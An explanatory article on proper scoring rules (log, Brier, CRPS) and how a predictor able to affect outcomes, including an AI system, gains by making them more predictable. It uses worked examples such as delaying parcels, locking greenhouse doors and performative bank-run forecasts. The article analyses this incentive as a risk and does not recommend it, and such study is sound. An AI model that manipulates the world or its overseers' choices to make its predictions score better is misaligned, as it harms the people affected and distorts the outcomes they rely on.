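# Why proper scoring rules reward making outcomes more predictable, not only more likely

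## What does a proper scoring rule reward when the predictor cannot affect the outcome?

A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts. Meteorologists use such formulas to grade weather forecasts, economists use them to get honest opinions from experts, and engineers use them to train machine-learning models. A predictor gets its best expected grade by stating the probabilities it believes. This is guaranteed only if the predictor can't influence the outcome. If it can, the same formula also rewards it for making the outcome less uncertain, whichever outcome becomes the likely one. The source of this incentive is present even when the predictor has no influence, but in that case it does no harm.

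### Grading a probability

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability to every possible outcome, such as "rain 70%, dry 30%" instead of "rain". Suppose a predictor, which may be a person, a statistical model or an AI system, forecasts whether it will rain tomorrow in some town. Let p be the probability of rain that the predictor states, and q the true probability, meaning the probability of rain given everything the predictor knows. A scoring rule takes the stated probabilities and the outcome that occurred, and returns a number, the score. Here a higher score is always better, but according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most of the recent work treats a lower score as better.

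Nearly everything that follows uses only two scoring rules. The first, the log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. A predictor that states 0.7 for rain scores ln 0.7 = −0.357 if it rains and ln 0.3 = −1.204 if it stays dry. A predictor gets the best possible score, 0, if it gave probability 1 to the outcome that occurred, and minus infinity if it gave that outcome probability 0. The rule goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wanted a way to encourage accurate probability estimates when he gave the 1951 lecture on which Good (1992), *Rational Decisions*, is based. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the loss on which developers train large language models is the log score with its sign reversed.

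For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with a minus sign in front. If rain counts as 1 and dry weather as 0, stating a 0.7 probability of rain scores −0.09 if it rains and −0.49 if it does not. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the rule because forecasters were gaming the grading schemes of his day. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he observed that it was often easier to work out how a forecast would score than to work out the weather. He wanted a scheme that would "influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". His original version adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain and treats low numbers as good, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the squared error used here.

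A predictor does not know the outcome when it makes a forecast, so it compares forecasts by their expected score. Let S(p,q) be the expected score for stating probability p of rain when the true probability is q. It equals q times the score if it rains plus 1 − q times the score if it stays dry. A scoring rule is proper if S(q,q) is at least as large as S(p,q) for every p and q. It is strictly proper if the two are equal only when p = q, so any misstatement lowers the expected score.

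Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.7 and the predictor considers three statements.

| Stated probability of rain | Expected log score | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 | 0.25 |

The bottom row comes from 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 = −0.765 for the log score, and from 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 for the squared error. The honest statement, p = q, has the best expected score under both rules, whatever the value of q. The expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope in p, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q. The expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², so the statement nearest the truth is best, and 0.5 and 0.9 tie because each is 0.2 away. The log score ranks 0.9 below 0.5 because it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

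Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the example of absolute error, the unsquared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected absolute error of 0.42, while stating 1 gives 0.30. A predictor graded this way should therefore state 1 whenever its belief is above one half. Other rules are proper but not strictly proper. One such rule gives a point whenever the outcome that the predictor called more likely occurs. Stating 0.51 and stating 0.99 get the same score under this rule, so an honest report gets the best expected score, but so do many other reports.

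### What an honest predictor can expect

Now let the predictor be honest, and ask how its expected score depends on the question. This is the honest-report score, G(q) = S(q,q).

| True probability q | G(q), log score | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | −0.325 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | −0.056 | 0.0099 |

For the Brier score, G(q) is the last column with a minus sign, −q(1 − q). Every row describes a predictor that is honest and exactly right about the probabilities. The differences between rows come entirely from the event. A coin flip gives the worst expected score, and a near-certainty gives almost the best score there is. (Under these two rules the table would read the same for 0.3 as for 0.7, or for 0.01 as for 0.99.)

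G is a convex function of q, meaning that a straight line joining any two points of its graph never passes below the graph between them. This is true for every proper scoring rule, and the proof in Waggoner (2017), *Proper Scoring Rules and Prediction Markets*, needs no calculus. If the predictor states p = 0.7 whatever the true probability q is, the two possible scores under the log score are fixed at −1.204 for dry and −0.357 for rain. Only the weights between them depend on q, so the expected score is a straight line in q. Stating 0.9 gives a steeper line, from −2.303 at q = 0 to −0.105 at q = 1, and every other possible statement has its own line. Because the rule is proper, the honest predictor's expected score at each q is on the highest line there. G is therefore the upper edge of a collection of straight lines, which is always convex.

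The picture also yields a formula. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove a result that, for a yes-or-no event, comes to

S(p,q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where g(p) is the slope of G at p. (If G has a corner at p, g(p) is the slope of any line that touches G there and stays on or below it elsewhere.) In words: to find the expected score of stating p when the truth is q, start on the curve at p and follow the tangent line across to q. Under the log score the slope at 0.7 is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. If the truth is 0.9, a predictor that states 0.7 can therefore expect −0.611 + 0.847 × 0.2 = −0.441, where an honest one expects −0.325. A convex curve lies on or above all its tangents, so the honest predictor never does worse.

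The theorem says that every proper scoring rule has a convex G, and that the formula turns every convex G into a proper scoring rule, which is strictly proper if G is strictly convex. The only technical condition is that scores must be finite, except that a predictor may score minus infinity when an outcome it gave zero probability occurs.

The computer scientist John McCarthy published a version of this result in 1956, without proof according to Border's *Convexity and incentive design*, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave another in 1971. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that someone had found an error in his paper affecting the case of only two possible weather outcomes, but that he had lost interest by then and never understood exactly what the problem was. Gneiting and Raftery's version is rigorous and covers the two-outcome case.

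In ordinary forecasting, the convexity of G rewards a predictor for gathering information. Say a predictor believes rain has probability 0.7, and could consult a radar image that will move its belief to either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal chances. Without the image it expects a log score of −0.611. With the image it expects the average of −0.693 and −0.325, which is −0.509. The expected score rises even though the image has no effect on whether it rains. Convexity guarantees that extra information of this kind never lowers the expected score. From the start, McCarthy wanted to pay the weatherman in a way that would lead him both to report his actual probabilities and to run the experiments his client would have chosen.

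Brier's paper gives a small real example in which it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart could do no better than state 0.3 every time, which would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale (lower is better, and scores are double those on the usual modern scale). Stating 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. The actual forecasts, which varied from occasion to occasion, scored 0.19.

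### Easy questions and hard ones

The G values in the table imply that equally good forecasters can expect very different scores if one predicts a more predictable outcome. A forecaster in a desert town where the chance of a dry day is 0.99 can expect a squared error of 0.0099. An equally honest and well-informed forecaster on a coast where the chance is 0.7 can expect 0.21, more than twenty times as much. Even if the desert forecaster carelessly states 0.9 instead of 0.99, the expected error rises only to 0.018. Border illustrates the point with Steve Martin's weatherman in *L.A. Story*, who forecasts accurately days ahead because the weather in Los Angeles never changes.

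Gneiting and Raftery describe this as a confounding of predictive performance with intrinsic predictability, and their first remedy is to compare predictors on exactly the same set of events. Every predictor then faces the same difficulty, so differences in average score reflect the forecasts. A common list also stops a predictor from picking only easy questions. Where the lists must differ, atmospheric scientists have used skill scores, which measure improvement over a reference forecast on a scale where the reference gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1. With a constant 0.3 as the reference, Brier's ten forecasts have a skill score of about 0.55. However, skill scores of this kind are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from hedging fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

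A proper scoring rule can reward predictability heavily without giving a predictor that cannot affect the outcome any reason to act on that reward. A forecaster in a desert may score well because rain there is easy to predict, but nothing it says or does can change a question's probability from 0.7 to 0.99. The effect of the question's difficulty on the forecaster's expected score is the same whatever it reports. Its report changes only the penalty for misstating its beliefs, which is zero if it reports honestly.

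A bonus that depends only on the outcome also leaves honest forecasting optimal. For example, a rule could add one point to the predictor's score whenever it rains, whatever the forecast. Gneiting and Raftery note that adding a term of this kind leaves a proper rule proper. The expected bonus is q, the true probability of rain, which does not depend on the forecast p. The bonus changes G and gives the predictor higher scores in wet places, but the predictor still does best by reporting the true probability. If the forecaster could make it rain, the bonus would give it a reason to do so.

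McCarthy recognized that the theory needed this condition. The fourth assumption of his 1956 paper is that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event" (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). The principal is whoever asks for the forecast and pays for it. Most later work makes the same assumption without stating it, which is reasonable for forecasts of something like a town's rainfall.

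McCarthy's assumption that the predictor cannot affect the outcome is much less safe when people read the forecast and respond. Drivers who hear that a road will be jammed take another route, and a gloomy economic outlook can change what investors do. A forecast that changes the probability of what it forecasts is called a performative forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues give a stylised case in which a newspaper prints an AI system's probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their formula, a printed probability of 0.30 makes the true probability about 0.25, while a printed 0.75 makes it about 0.77. Because the true probability q depends on the printed probability p, the predictor has no single fixed q to report. A predictor can also change an outcome in other ways, as a rain forecaster with a cloud-seeding aircraft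 might, and the assumption rules that out too.

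## Why does a predictor that can affect the outcome gain by making it more certain?

Once the rain forecaster has a cloud-seeding aircraft, it can raise its expected score by changing the true probability of rain, q, as well as by choosing the probability it states, p. To see how much each can add, we can split the expected score into a part that depends on p and a part that depends only on q.

### Splitting the expected score

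The starting point is the formula for the expected log score:

S(p,q) = q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

Add and subtract q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is what the predictor would expect if it stated q. Regrouping the terms gives

S(p,q) = [q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)] − [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

The first bracket is G(q), the score for an honest report. Its negative is the Shannon entropy of the outcome, H(q), which measures uncertainty. H(q) is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, ln 2 ≈ 0.693, when both outcomes are equally likely. The bracket after the minus sign is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the true ones. So the expected log score is minus the entropy of q, minus the divergence between q and p. Waggoner does the same subtraction for any number of outcomes, summing over all of them instead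 of using two terms.

Under the log score, every misstatement lowers the expected score, so the divergence is never negative and is zero only if p = q.

In the earlier rain example, the true probability of rain was 0.7 and the overconfident forecaster stated 0.9. Its expected score of −0.765 is the negative sum of the entropy, 0.611, and the divergence, 0.154. Stating 0.7 would have eliminated the divergence, but no forecast could have reduced the entropy.

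The expected Brier score, q(1 − q) + (p − q)², is already split this way. Boeken and colleagues point out that q(1 − q) is the variance of the outcome. If the true probability q is 0.7 and the reported probability p is 0.9, the variance adds 0.21 to the expected score and the misstatement adds 0.04.

Any proper scoring rule allows this split, because each rule has an entropy and a divergence of its own. The entropy is −G(q), and the divergence is whatever a predictor loses by stating p instead of q. To call a rule proper is just to say that this loss is never negative. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the two quantities this way, for scores that count as penalties. (Readers who go to Gneiting and Raftery should know that they give the name "entropy function" to G itself, so that in their paper a higher value means less uncertainty.)

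### Why certainty is the best the predictor can do

The report p appears only in the divergence, which is already zero for an honest predictor. Any further gain has to come from lowering the entropy of q, which the predictor can do if it can affect the outcome.

This reasoning assumes that the predictor affects the world other than through its forecast, as with the aircraft, and then forecasts honestly. When the forecast itself changes the outcome, the predictor can't choose p and q separately, and its best-scoring forecast may be inaccurate.

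For every proper rule, the expected score G is highest at a distribution that makes one outcome certain. Suppose the possible outcomes have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. Someone who will learn the outcome before predicting it expects the average of the scores for certainty, weighted by those probabilities. Because G is convex, that average is at least G(q). The largest of the scores is at least the average, so there is at least one outcome that would give a score of G(q) or better if it were certain. If the rule is strictly proper, the score would be strictly better, unless the outcome was already certain. In the set of possible distributions, the ones that give an outcome probability 1 are the corners, so G is highest at a corner.

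Under the log and Brier scores every corner scores exactly 0, so the predictor has no reason to prefer one certain outcome to another. (Rules that treat the outcomes asymmetrically can make one corner better than the rest.)

Suppose a firm pays a predictor by log score to forecast whether a delayed parcel will arrive on Friday. If nobody interferes, the chance that it will is 30%. But the predictor knows people at the depot and could have the parcel moved up or down the queue, or sent by taxi. The predictor reports the true probability whatever it does.

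| What the predictor does | Chance of arrival on Friday | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | −0.611 | −0.21 |
| Has the parcel moved up the queue | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.25 |
| Has the parcel moved down the queue | 0.1 | −0.325 | −0.09 |
| Puts the parcel in a taxi | 0.9 | −0.325 | −0.09 |

Moving the parcel up the queue makes arrival on Friday much more likely, but lowers the predictor's expected log score by 0.082. Moving it down raises the expected score by 0.286. The taxi raises the score by exactly the same amount, although it speeds the parcel up instead of delaying it. If delaying a parcel is easier than speeding it up, as it probably is, the predictor does best by delaying it, and the firm pays it for doing so.

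The predictor's expected score is the same at a 70% chance of arrival as at 30%, because the entropy is the same. Raising the chance from 30% to anything below 70% lowers its score. If the predictor can change the chance only slightly, it does best to make the more likely outcome even more likely. Near 30%, lowering the chance of arrival by one percentage point raises its score by about 0.009. At exactly 50%, a one-point change in either direction raises it by only 0.0002, because G is flat there.

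With more than two outcomes, predictability can rise even while the most likely outcome becomes less likely. Suppose a parcel will arrive on Friday with probability 0.6, on Saturday with 0.2 or on Monday with 0.2. An honest predictor's expected log score is −0.950. If the predictor could prevent a Monday arrival, but doing so made Friday and Saturday equally likely, its expected score would rise to −0.693, even though Friday's probability would fall to 0.5. The score improves because entropy depends on how the probability is spread over all the outcomes. The expected Brier score, summed over the three outcomes, also improves, from −0.56 to −0.50.

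Hudson (2024) concludes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a predictor whose forecasts have influence gains by making the distribution of outcomes more extreme. Hudson worries about what this could do to inflation, crime and healthcare, which people already forecast and which respond to the forecasts. Hudson's worst example is that a dead person is much easier to predict than a living one. Entropy is as low when a terrible outcome is certain as when a good one is, but the example doesn't show that any predictor could or would cause a death.

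A predictor can also lower the entropy by changing which outcome it is scored on. Boeken and colleagues imagine that traffic jams are hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on an alternative, Route B. The forecaster announces a terrible jam on Route A, so all the drivers take Route B, and the forecaster is scored only on Route B. The announcement about Route A was false, but it doesn't lower the forecaster's score because no one drove there.

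### Forecasting a quantity

Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as a price or a temperature. The predictor then gains by making the quantity fluctuate less, which is called variance suppression.

Suppose a predictor forecasts the temperature in a greenhouse at noon, and that the temperature follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a quantity, the log score is the logarithm of the height of the forecast's curve at the value x that occurred. For a normal forecast this is −½ ln(2πσ²) − (x − μ)²/(2σ²), which Gneiting gives in a set of slides as a penalty, with the sign reversed. If the forecast is honest, (x − μ)² is σ² on average, so the last term averages −½ whatever σ is. The expected log score is therefore

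−ln σ − 1.419.

Halving σ adds ln 2 ≈ 0.693 to the expected score, whether σ falls from 4 degrees to 2 or from 0.2 to 0.1. The expected score does not depend on the mean μ. A predictor that also controls a greenhouse's heating therefore has the same expected score whether it holds the temperature steady at 22 °C or equally steady at 2 °C, even though the tomatoes die at 2 °C.

Meteorologists more often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for quantities. It treats the forecast as a collection of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each threshold, such as whether the temperature will be at or below 15 degrees, at or below 15.1, and so on. It then integrates the squared error over all thresholds, with a minus sign in front so that higher is better. Gneiting and Raftery show that an honest predictor's expected score is minus half the average gap between two independent draws from the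 distribution. For a normal distribution, this is −σ/√π, or about −0.564σ, which is proportional to the standard deviation and again doesn't depend on the mean.

The simplest method is to ask for a single number and grade it by squared error. The best answer is then the mean, and its expected squared error is the variance, σ².

| Standard deviation | Expected log score | Expected CRPS | Expected squared error, with a minus sign |
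|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.805 | −2.257 | −16 |
| 2 | −2.112 | −1.128 | −4 |
| 1 | −1.419 | −0.564 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.726 | −0.282 | −0.25 |

Every scoring rule in the table rewards a steadier outcome, but the reward for each halving of the standard deviation differs. Under the log score, every halving is worth 0.693. Under the CRPS, each halving is worth half as much as the one before, and under squared error a quarter as much. A predictor graded by squared error therefore gets most of its possible gain from reducing the largest fluctuations, while one graded by log score gains as much by cutting the standard deviation from 0.2 degrees to 0.1 as from 4 to 2.

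The log score for a quantity also has no upper limit, because the curve gets taller without bound as σ shrinks towards zero, and the expected score grows with it. Gneiting and Raftery mention that this caused trouble in a competition on predictive uncertainty, held at a workshop in Southampton in April 2005, even though nobody could influence the outcomes. The targets could take only certain values, so the log score encouraged artificially tall spikes at those values. They add that the problem disappears if the rule uses cumulative probabilities, as the CRPS does, or if forecasts may put probability only on values that can occur. The second remedy also gives the log score a ceiling, since the forecast is then a list of probabilities, none of which can exceed 1.

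### Removing what the predictor cannot see

Because q depends on what the predictor knows, the entropy in its score reflects both its own ignorance and pure chance. Waghmare and Ziegel make this precise with a theorem. A scoring rule is proper exactly when, whatever information a forecaster sees before each forecast, the forecaster can do no better on average than to report the distribution of the outcome given that information. Oesterheld and colleagues use the same idea when they model influence. Their predictor averages over any factor it is uncertain about, which makes that factor part of q.

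A predictor therefore gains as much from removing a cause it can't observe as from removing chance. Suppose three independent influences move the greenhouse's noon temperature. Sunshine has a standard deviation of 6 degrees, doors that the staff leave open have 4, and pure chance has 3. The predictor can forecast the sunshine perfectly but has no information about the doors. The variances of independent influences add up, so it faces a variance of 16 + 9 = 25, or a standard deviation of 5 degrees.

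If the predictor gets the doors locked, its standard deviation falls from 5 to 3 and its expected log score rises by ln(5/3) = 0.511. Installing a sensor that shows whether the doors are open has the same effect on both. Blackout blinds would not raise its score, even though sunshine is the largest of the three influences, because the predictor already accounts for sunshine. The incentive therefore depends on what this particular predictor finds hard to predict, and a better-informed predictor would have less reason to lock the doors.

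With the sensor, the predictor earns its reward by gathering information, which is ordinary and harmless, but with the locked doors it earns the same reward by changing the greenhouse. Because the scores are identical, anyone who has only the scores can't tell which happened.

Some causes are visible to the predictor but too complicated for it to model. Imagine a lamp that is lit whenever an odd number of ten switches are on. A predictor that sees all the switches but hasn't worked out the rule can do no better than state 0.5 each time, for an expected log score of −0.693. The switches fully determine whether the lamp is lit, so the entropy is zero and the whole loss is divergence. Taping nine of the switches in place would leave a pattern that almost any predictor could learn from a few trials, raising its expected score close to 0. Simplifying the environment can therefore help a predictor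 with limited abilities both by lowering the entropy and by making its mistakes smaller.

A predictor can gain even without changing the probability of the event. Suppose the depot draws lots to choose which 30% of parcels go out on Friday. If the draw takes place after the forecast, the predictor states 0.3 and its expected score is −0.611. If it persuades the depot to hold the draw a day earlier, it knows the result when it makes the forecast, and its expected score is 0. The parcel has a 30% chance in both cases, but the earlier draw settles the outcome before the forecast.

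### Many questions in a row

Predictors usually answer long series of questions, and their scores add up. Suppose a predictor under the log score forecasts one yes-or-no event, sees what happens, and then forecasts another. The probability of any pair of answers is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, so the two scores add up to the log of the pair's probability. An honest predictor's expected total is therefore minus the entropy of the pair, treated as one question with four possible answers. Information theorists call this the chain rule, and it holds for a series of any length.

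Two independent coin flips cost the predictor 2 × 0.693 = 1.386. If the second coin always copied the first, the pair would cost 0.693, although each coin taken by itself would still come up heads half the time. So a predictor that forecasts a person, a market or a machine over a long period gains if the thing it forecasts falls into a routine, and doesn't need any particular routine to be the one. (Brier scores also add up over a series, but their total isn't the Brier entropy of the combined question.)

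A lasting change raises the predictor's score on every later question. Suppose the firm asks about a new parcel every day for 100 days, each with a 30% chance of arriving on time. Reorganising the depot so that the chance falls permanently to 10% raises the predictor's expected score by 0.286 per day. The total gain is 28.6 if this happens on the first morning, but only 0.286 if it happens on the last. A predictor that wants the highest total may even accept a bad start. If the reorganisation is chaotic and parcels in the first week have a 50% chance of arriving on time, the predictor loses 0.082 a day for seven days, or 0.576, compared with leaving the depot alone. It recovers that loss in a little over two days once the chance falls to 10%. A predictor that cares only about today's score would have no reason to accept the chaotic week.

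### How large the gain can be

On a single question, an honest predictor scored by the log or Brier score can't gain more from influencing the outcome than the entropy it started with, because entropy can't fall below zero. For a yes-or-no event under the log score, this limit is at most 0.693, and for the parcel at 30% it is 0.611. Under the Brier score, the two figures are 0.25 and 0.21. If the event already has a probability of 0.99, the limit under the log score is only 0.056. Questions with many possible answers can allow larger gains. With 1,000 equally likely outcomes, the limit under the log score is ln 1,000 = 6.908, about ten times that of a coin flip.

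This ceiling equals what the predictor would gain by learning the answer in advance, so no amount of influence over the outcome can gain it more than that on the same question.

How the gain changes as the outcome nears certainty depends on how we measure the steps. The gain per percentage point grows, from 0.0002 in expected log score between 50% and 51% to 0.042 between 98% and 99%. But making something reliable usually means removing causes of failure one after another, so it may be more natural to measure the gain each time the predictor cuts the remaining chance of a surprise to a tenth.

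| Probability of the likelier outcome | Left to gain, log score | Left to gain, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 0.0079 | 0.0010 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |

Counted this way, the gains shrink quickly. Under the log score, raising the outcome's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.269 to the expected score, raising it to 0.999 adds another 0.048, and raising it to 0.9999 adds 0.007.

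Near certainty, the log score rewards further certainty more than the Brier score does. The step from 0.99 to 0.999 gains 0.048 under the log score and 0.0089 under the Brier score. Because the two rules use different scales, it is fairer to divide each gain by the entropy of a coin flip under the same rule, which gives 6.9% for the log score and 3.6% for the Brier score. The difference comes from the slope of G, which is ln(q/(1 − q)) for the log score and 2q − 1 for the Brier score. As q approaches 1, the log score's slope grows without limit, while the Brier score's slope never exceeds 1. When the chance of a surprise is a small number e, the remaining entropy is roughly e under the Brier score and e × (1 + ln(1/e)) under the log score. A predictor graded by log score would therefore keep removing small risks for somewhat longer than one graded by Brier score.

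The predictor profits from influencing the outcome only if the expected payment rises by more than the influence costs. Multiplying a proper rule by a positive constant keeps it proper, which Waggoner leaves as an exercise. A firm can therefore pay 1 euro or 1,000 euros per unit of log score without changing the predictor's incentive to report honestly, but the gain from influencing the outcome grows by the same factor. At 100 euros per unit, influence over the parcel is worth at most 61 euros to the predictor. A 40-euro taxi that raises the chance of arrival to 90% would raise the expected payment by only 29 euros, so the predictor would not pay for it. A free phone call asking the depot to move the parcel down the queue would also raise the expected payment by 29 euros. At 1,000 euros per unit, the taxi would be profitable too, but the phone call would still be more profitable because it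 is free.

The ceiling applies to each question separately, and one action can affect many questions. Suppose the firm has 1,000 parcels at the same depot, each with a 30% chance of arriving on Friday, and asks for all the forecasts on Thursday. The predictor gains 0.611 on each parcel by cancelling the Friday delivery. At 100 euros per unit, that is about 61,000 euros in total.

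## How does this differ from making a particular forecast or outcome come true?

A proper scoring rule rewards a predictor for reducing uncertainty, which is a different aim from making a particular forecast come true or bringing about a particular outcome. The rule can still lead to behavior that resembles either one. For example, a predictor that forecasts a late parcel and then phones the depot to hold it back looks as if it is trying to make its forecast come true, or as if it wants the parcel to be late.

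The parcel from the earlier example has a 30% chance of arriving on Friday. Suppose the depot picks Friday's parcels by lot that morning, with more tickets for parcels further up the queue, and the forecast is due on Thursday. Someone who wants the parcel delivered on Friday puts it in a taxi, which raises the chance to 90%. Someone who has told the customer that the odds are even, and wants to be right, moves the parcel up the queue until the chance is exactly 50%. A predictor rewarded by log score gets the depot to draw the lots on Wednesday, so that it knows the result before it forecasts. It can then state 0 or 1 and score 0 instead of an expected −0.611.

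The early draw doesn't help anyone else. It makes neither outcome more likely, and a customer who heard "even odds" has still heard something false.

The expected score is the sum of an entropy and a divergence. Someone who wants a stated forecast p to be accurate holds p fixed and changes the outcome distribution q until the divergence is zero. Someone who wants a particular outcome moves its probability towards 1 and ignores p. A predictor scored by a proper rule makes that sum as small as it can.

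### Acting before the forecast and acting after it

How a predictor can shrink that sum depends on whether it acts before or after it reports. If it acts first, it can then report honestly, so only the entropy matters.

If it reports first, it can no longer change p, and its expected log score is a straight line in the true probability:

S(p,q) = ln(1 − p) + q ln(p/(1 − p)).

A predictor that has stated a 0.3 chance of the parcel arriving scores −0.357 if it is late and −1.204 if it arrives. Its expected score rises by about 0.0085 for every percentage point by which it lowers the chance of arrival, until that chance reaches zero. A predictor that has stated 0.5 scores −0.693 either way, so it has no incentive to influence whether the parcel arrives.

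| What the predictor does | Chance of arrival | Expected log score if it reports honestly afterwards | If it has already stated 0.3 | If it has already stated 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | −0.611 | −0.611 | −0.693 |
| Has the lots drawn early | 0.3 | 0 | −0.611 | −0.693 |
| Has the parcel moved up the queue | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.780 | −0.693 |
| Has the parcel moved down the queue | 0.1 | −0.325 | −0.441 | −0.693 |
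| Puts the parcel in a taxi | 0.9 | −0.325 | −1.119 | −0.693 |

Once the predictor has stated 0.3, the early draw doesn't help it, because it can't use what it learns. Taking the taxi, which previously tied with moving the parcel down the queue, is now the worst action in the table. It still cuts the entropy to 0.325, but it also creates a divergence of 0.794 between the forecast and the true probability.

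Once a predictor has reported, it scores best if the outcome it called more likely happens. This is as close as a proper rule comes to rewarding someone for making a forecast come true, but the two still differ. Suppose a forecaster has given each of 100 parcels a 30% chance of arriving. Its forecasts are accurate if 30 parcels arrive, which gives a total log score of −61.1, whereas its score is highest if none arrive, at −35.7. The score is higher even though the forecasts are then badly wrong as probabilities, because the entropy falls by more than the divergence rises.

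The incentive to make the favoured outcome more likely grows with the confidence of the report. For any proper rule it equals g(p), the slope of G at the stated probability p. Under the log score, an extra percentage point of probability for the favoured outcome adds nothing to the expected score after a report of 50%, 0.022 after 90% and 0.046 after 99%. Under the Brier score, the last two figures are 0.0080 and 0.0098. A forecaster that has published 99% and sees the chance slipping to 90% can expect to lose 0.414 under the log score, so it has a good reason to make the outcome more likely.

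Much of the older literature on manipulation concerns people in this position. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) worried about prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. A market on whether a terrorist attack will occur may encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on whether a product will ship may encourage sabotage. A trader who already holds contracts that pay out if the launch fails resembles a predictor that has already stated a low probability of success.

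Reporting first matters less if the predictor plans ahead. A predictor that intends to move the parcel down the queue after reporting should state 0.1, for an expected score of −0.325, because stating 0.3 would give −0.441. If it intends to send a taxi, it should state 0.9, which also gives −0.325. For every plan, the best report is the probability that the plan will produce, so the predictor compares plans by G(q), just as it would if it acted first. (It can't recover the value of the early draw this way, because it reports before the lots are drawn.) Before reporting, the predictor has no reason to prefer a delayed parcel to a hurried one. After stating 0.1, it prefers the delay, because calling the taxi would lower its expected score to −2.083.

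Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014) analysed this case in *Predicting Own Action* for people who forecast their own behaviour. In their example, a client wants a photograph of a location and asks a worker today for the probabilities that she will take it tomorrow by day and by night. The client then pays her under a strictly proper scoring rule, based on how well her forecast matches what she does. Whether she prefers day or night depends on the weather, which she learns only tomorrow.

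| | Sunny (70%) | Cloudy (20%) | Rainy (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to her of working by day | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Value to her of working by night | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Without any payment, she would work by day in the sun and by night in the rain, and would have no preference when it was cloudy. Suppose she plans to toss a coin on cloudy days and therefore declares an 80% probability of working by day. Under the rule that Oka and colleagues use, with a maximum payment of 5, that declaration earns her 4.85 if she works by day and 1.21 if she works by night. So she now prefers to work by day when it is cloudy, which makes her real probability of daytime work 90%. Her best plan is to declare 90% and work by day whenever it is cloudy.

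The effect is stronger with a maximum payment of 10. She now does best to declare that she will certainly work by day, and to do so even in the rain, when working by day is worth nothing to her and working by night would be worth 8. This rigid plan loses her 0.8 in value on average, but it raises her expected payment from about 9.06 to 10. The client gets a perfectly accurate forecast, but when it rains she photographs by day only because she said she would.

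Oka and colleagues prove that the worker's best declaration matches what she later does, whatever her preferences, if and only if the payment rule is strictly proper. They treat this match as the purpose of the scheme, since an electricity company or a bus operator wants customers to do what they said they would. But the rule makes declarations accurate partly by making behaviour more rigid. In their simulations with eight possible actions and four scenarios, the worker kept fewer actions open in her plan as the payment rose.

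### When the forecast is the action

Many predictors influence events only because people read their forecasts. The true probability q is then a function of the published probability p, q = f(p). A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means it is accurate once readers have reacted to it.

In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the formula connecting the newspaper's printed probability to the true probability of a run is

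f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term vanishes at the three fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper prints any of them, exactly that share of such banks will suffer a run. All three forecasts are therefore accurate, but their expected log scores differ. The score is −0.325 at both 10% and 90%, and −0.673 at 60%. A predictor that maximizes its expected log score would avoid 60% but be indifferent between 10% and 90%, even though a run is unlikely at 10% and very likely at 90%.

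The result would be different again if the newspaper ignored the score and only tried to match its forecast to the true probability. Suppose it measures that probability each day and prints it the next morning. If it starts at 50%, the forecast drifts down, because printing 50% produces a true probability of 47.6%, and it ends up near 10%. If it starts at 70%, the forecast drifts up to 90%. The result depends on the starting forecast, and nothing in the procedure favours a more predictable bank over a less predictable one.

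The tie between 10% and 90% holds only if the predictor must be accurate. If it may print any figure, the tie breaks in favour of the run. Printing 97% produces a true probability of about 94% and an expected log score of −0.252. The best figure at the low end, a little over 5%, gives only −0.301. The formula makes readers respond more strongly to changes near 90% than near 10%, so a predictor that exaggerates there gets more predictability in return. (The best report is usually not a fixed point, because near an accurate forecast a small misstatement costs almost nothing, while the shift in the outcome that it causes brings a gain.)

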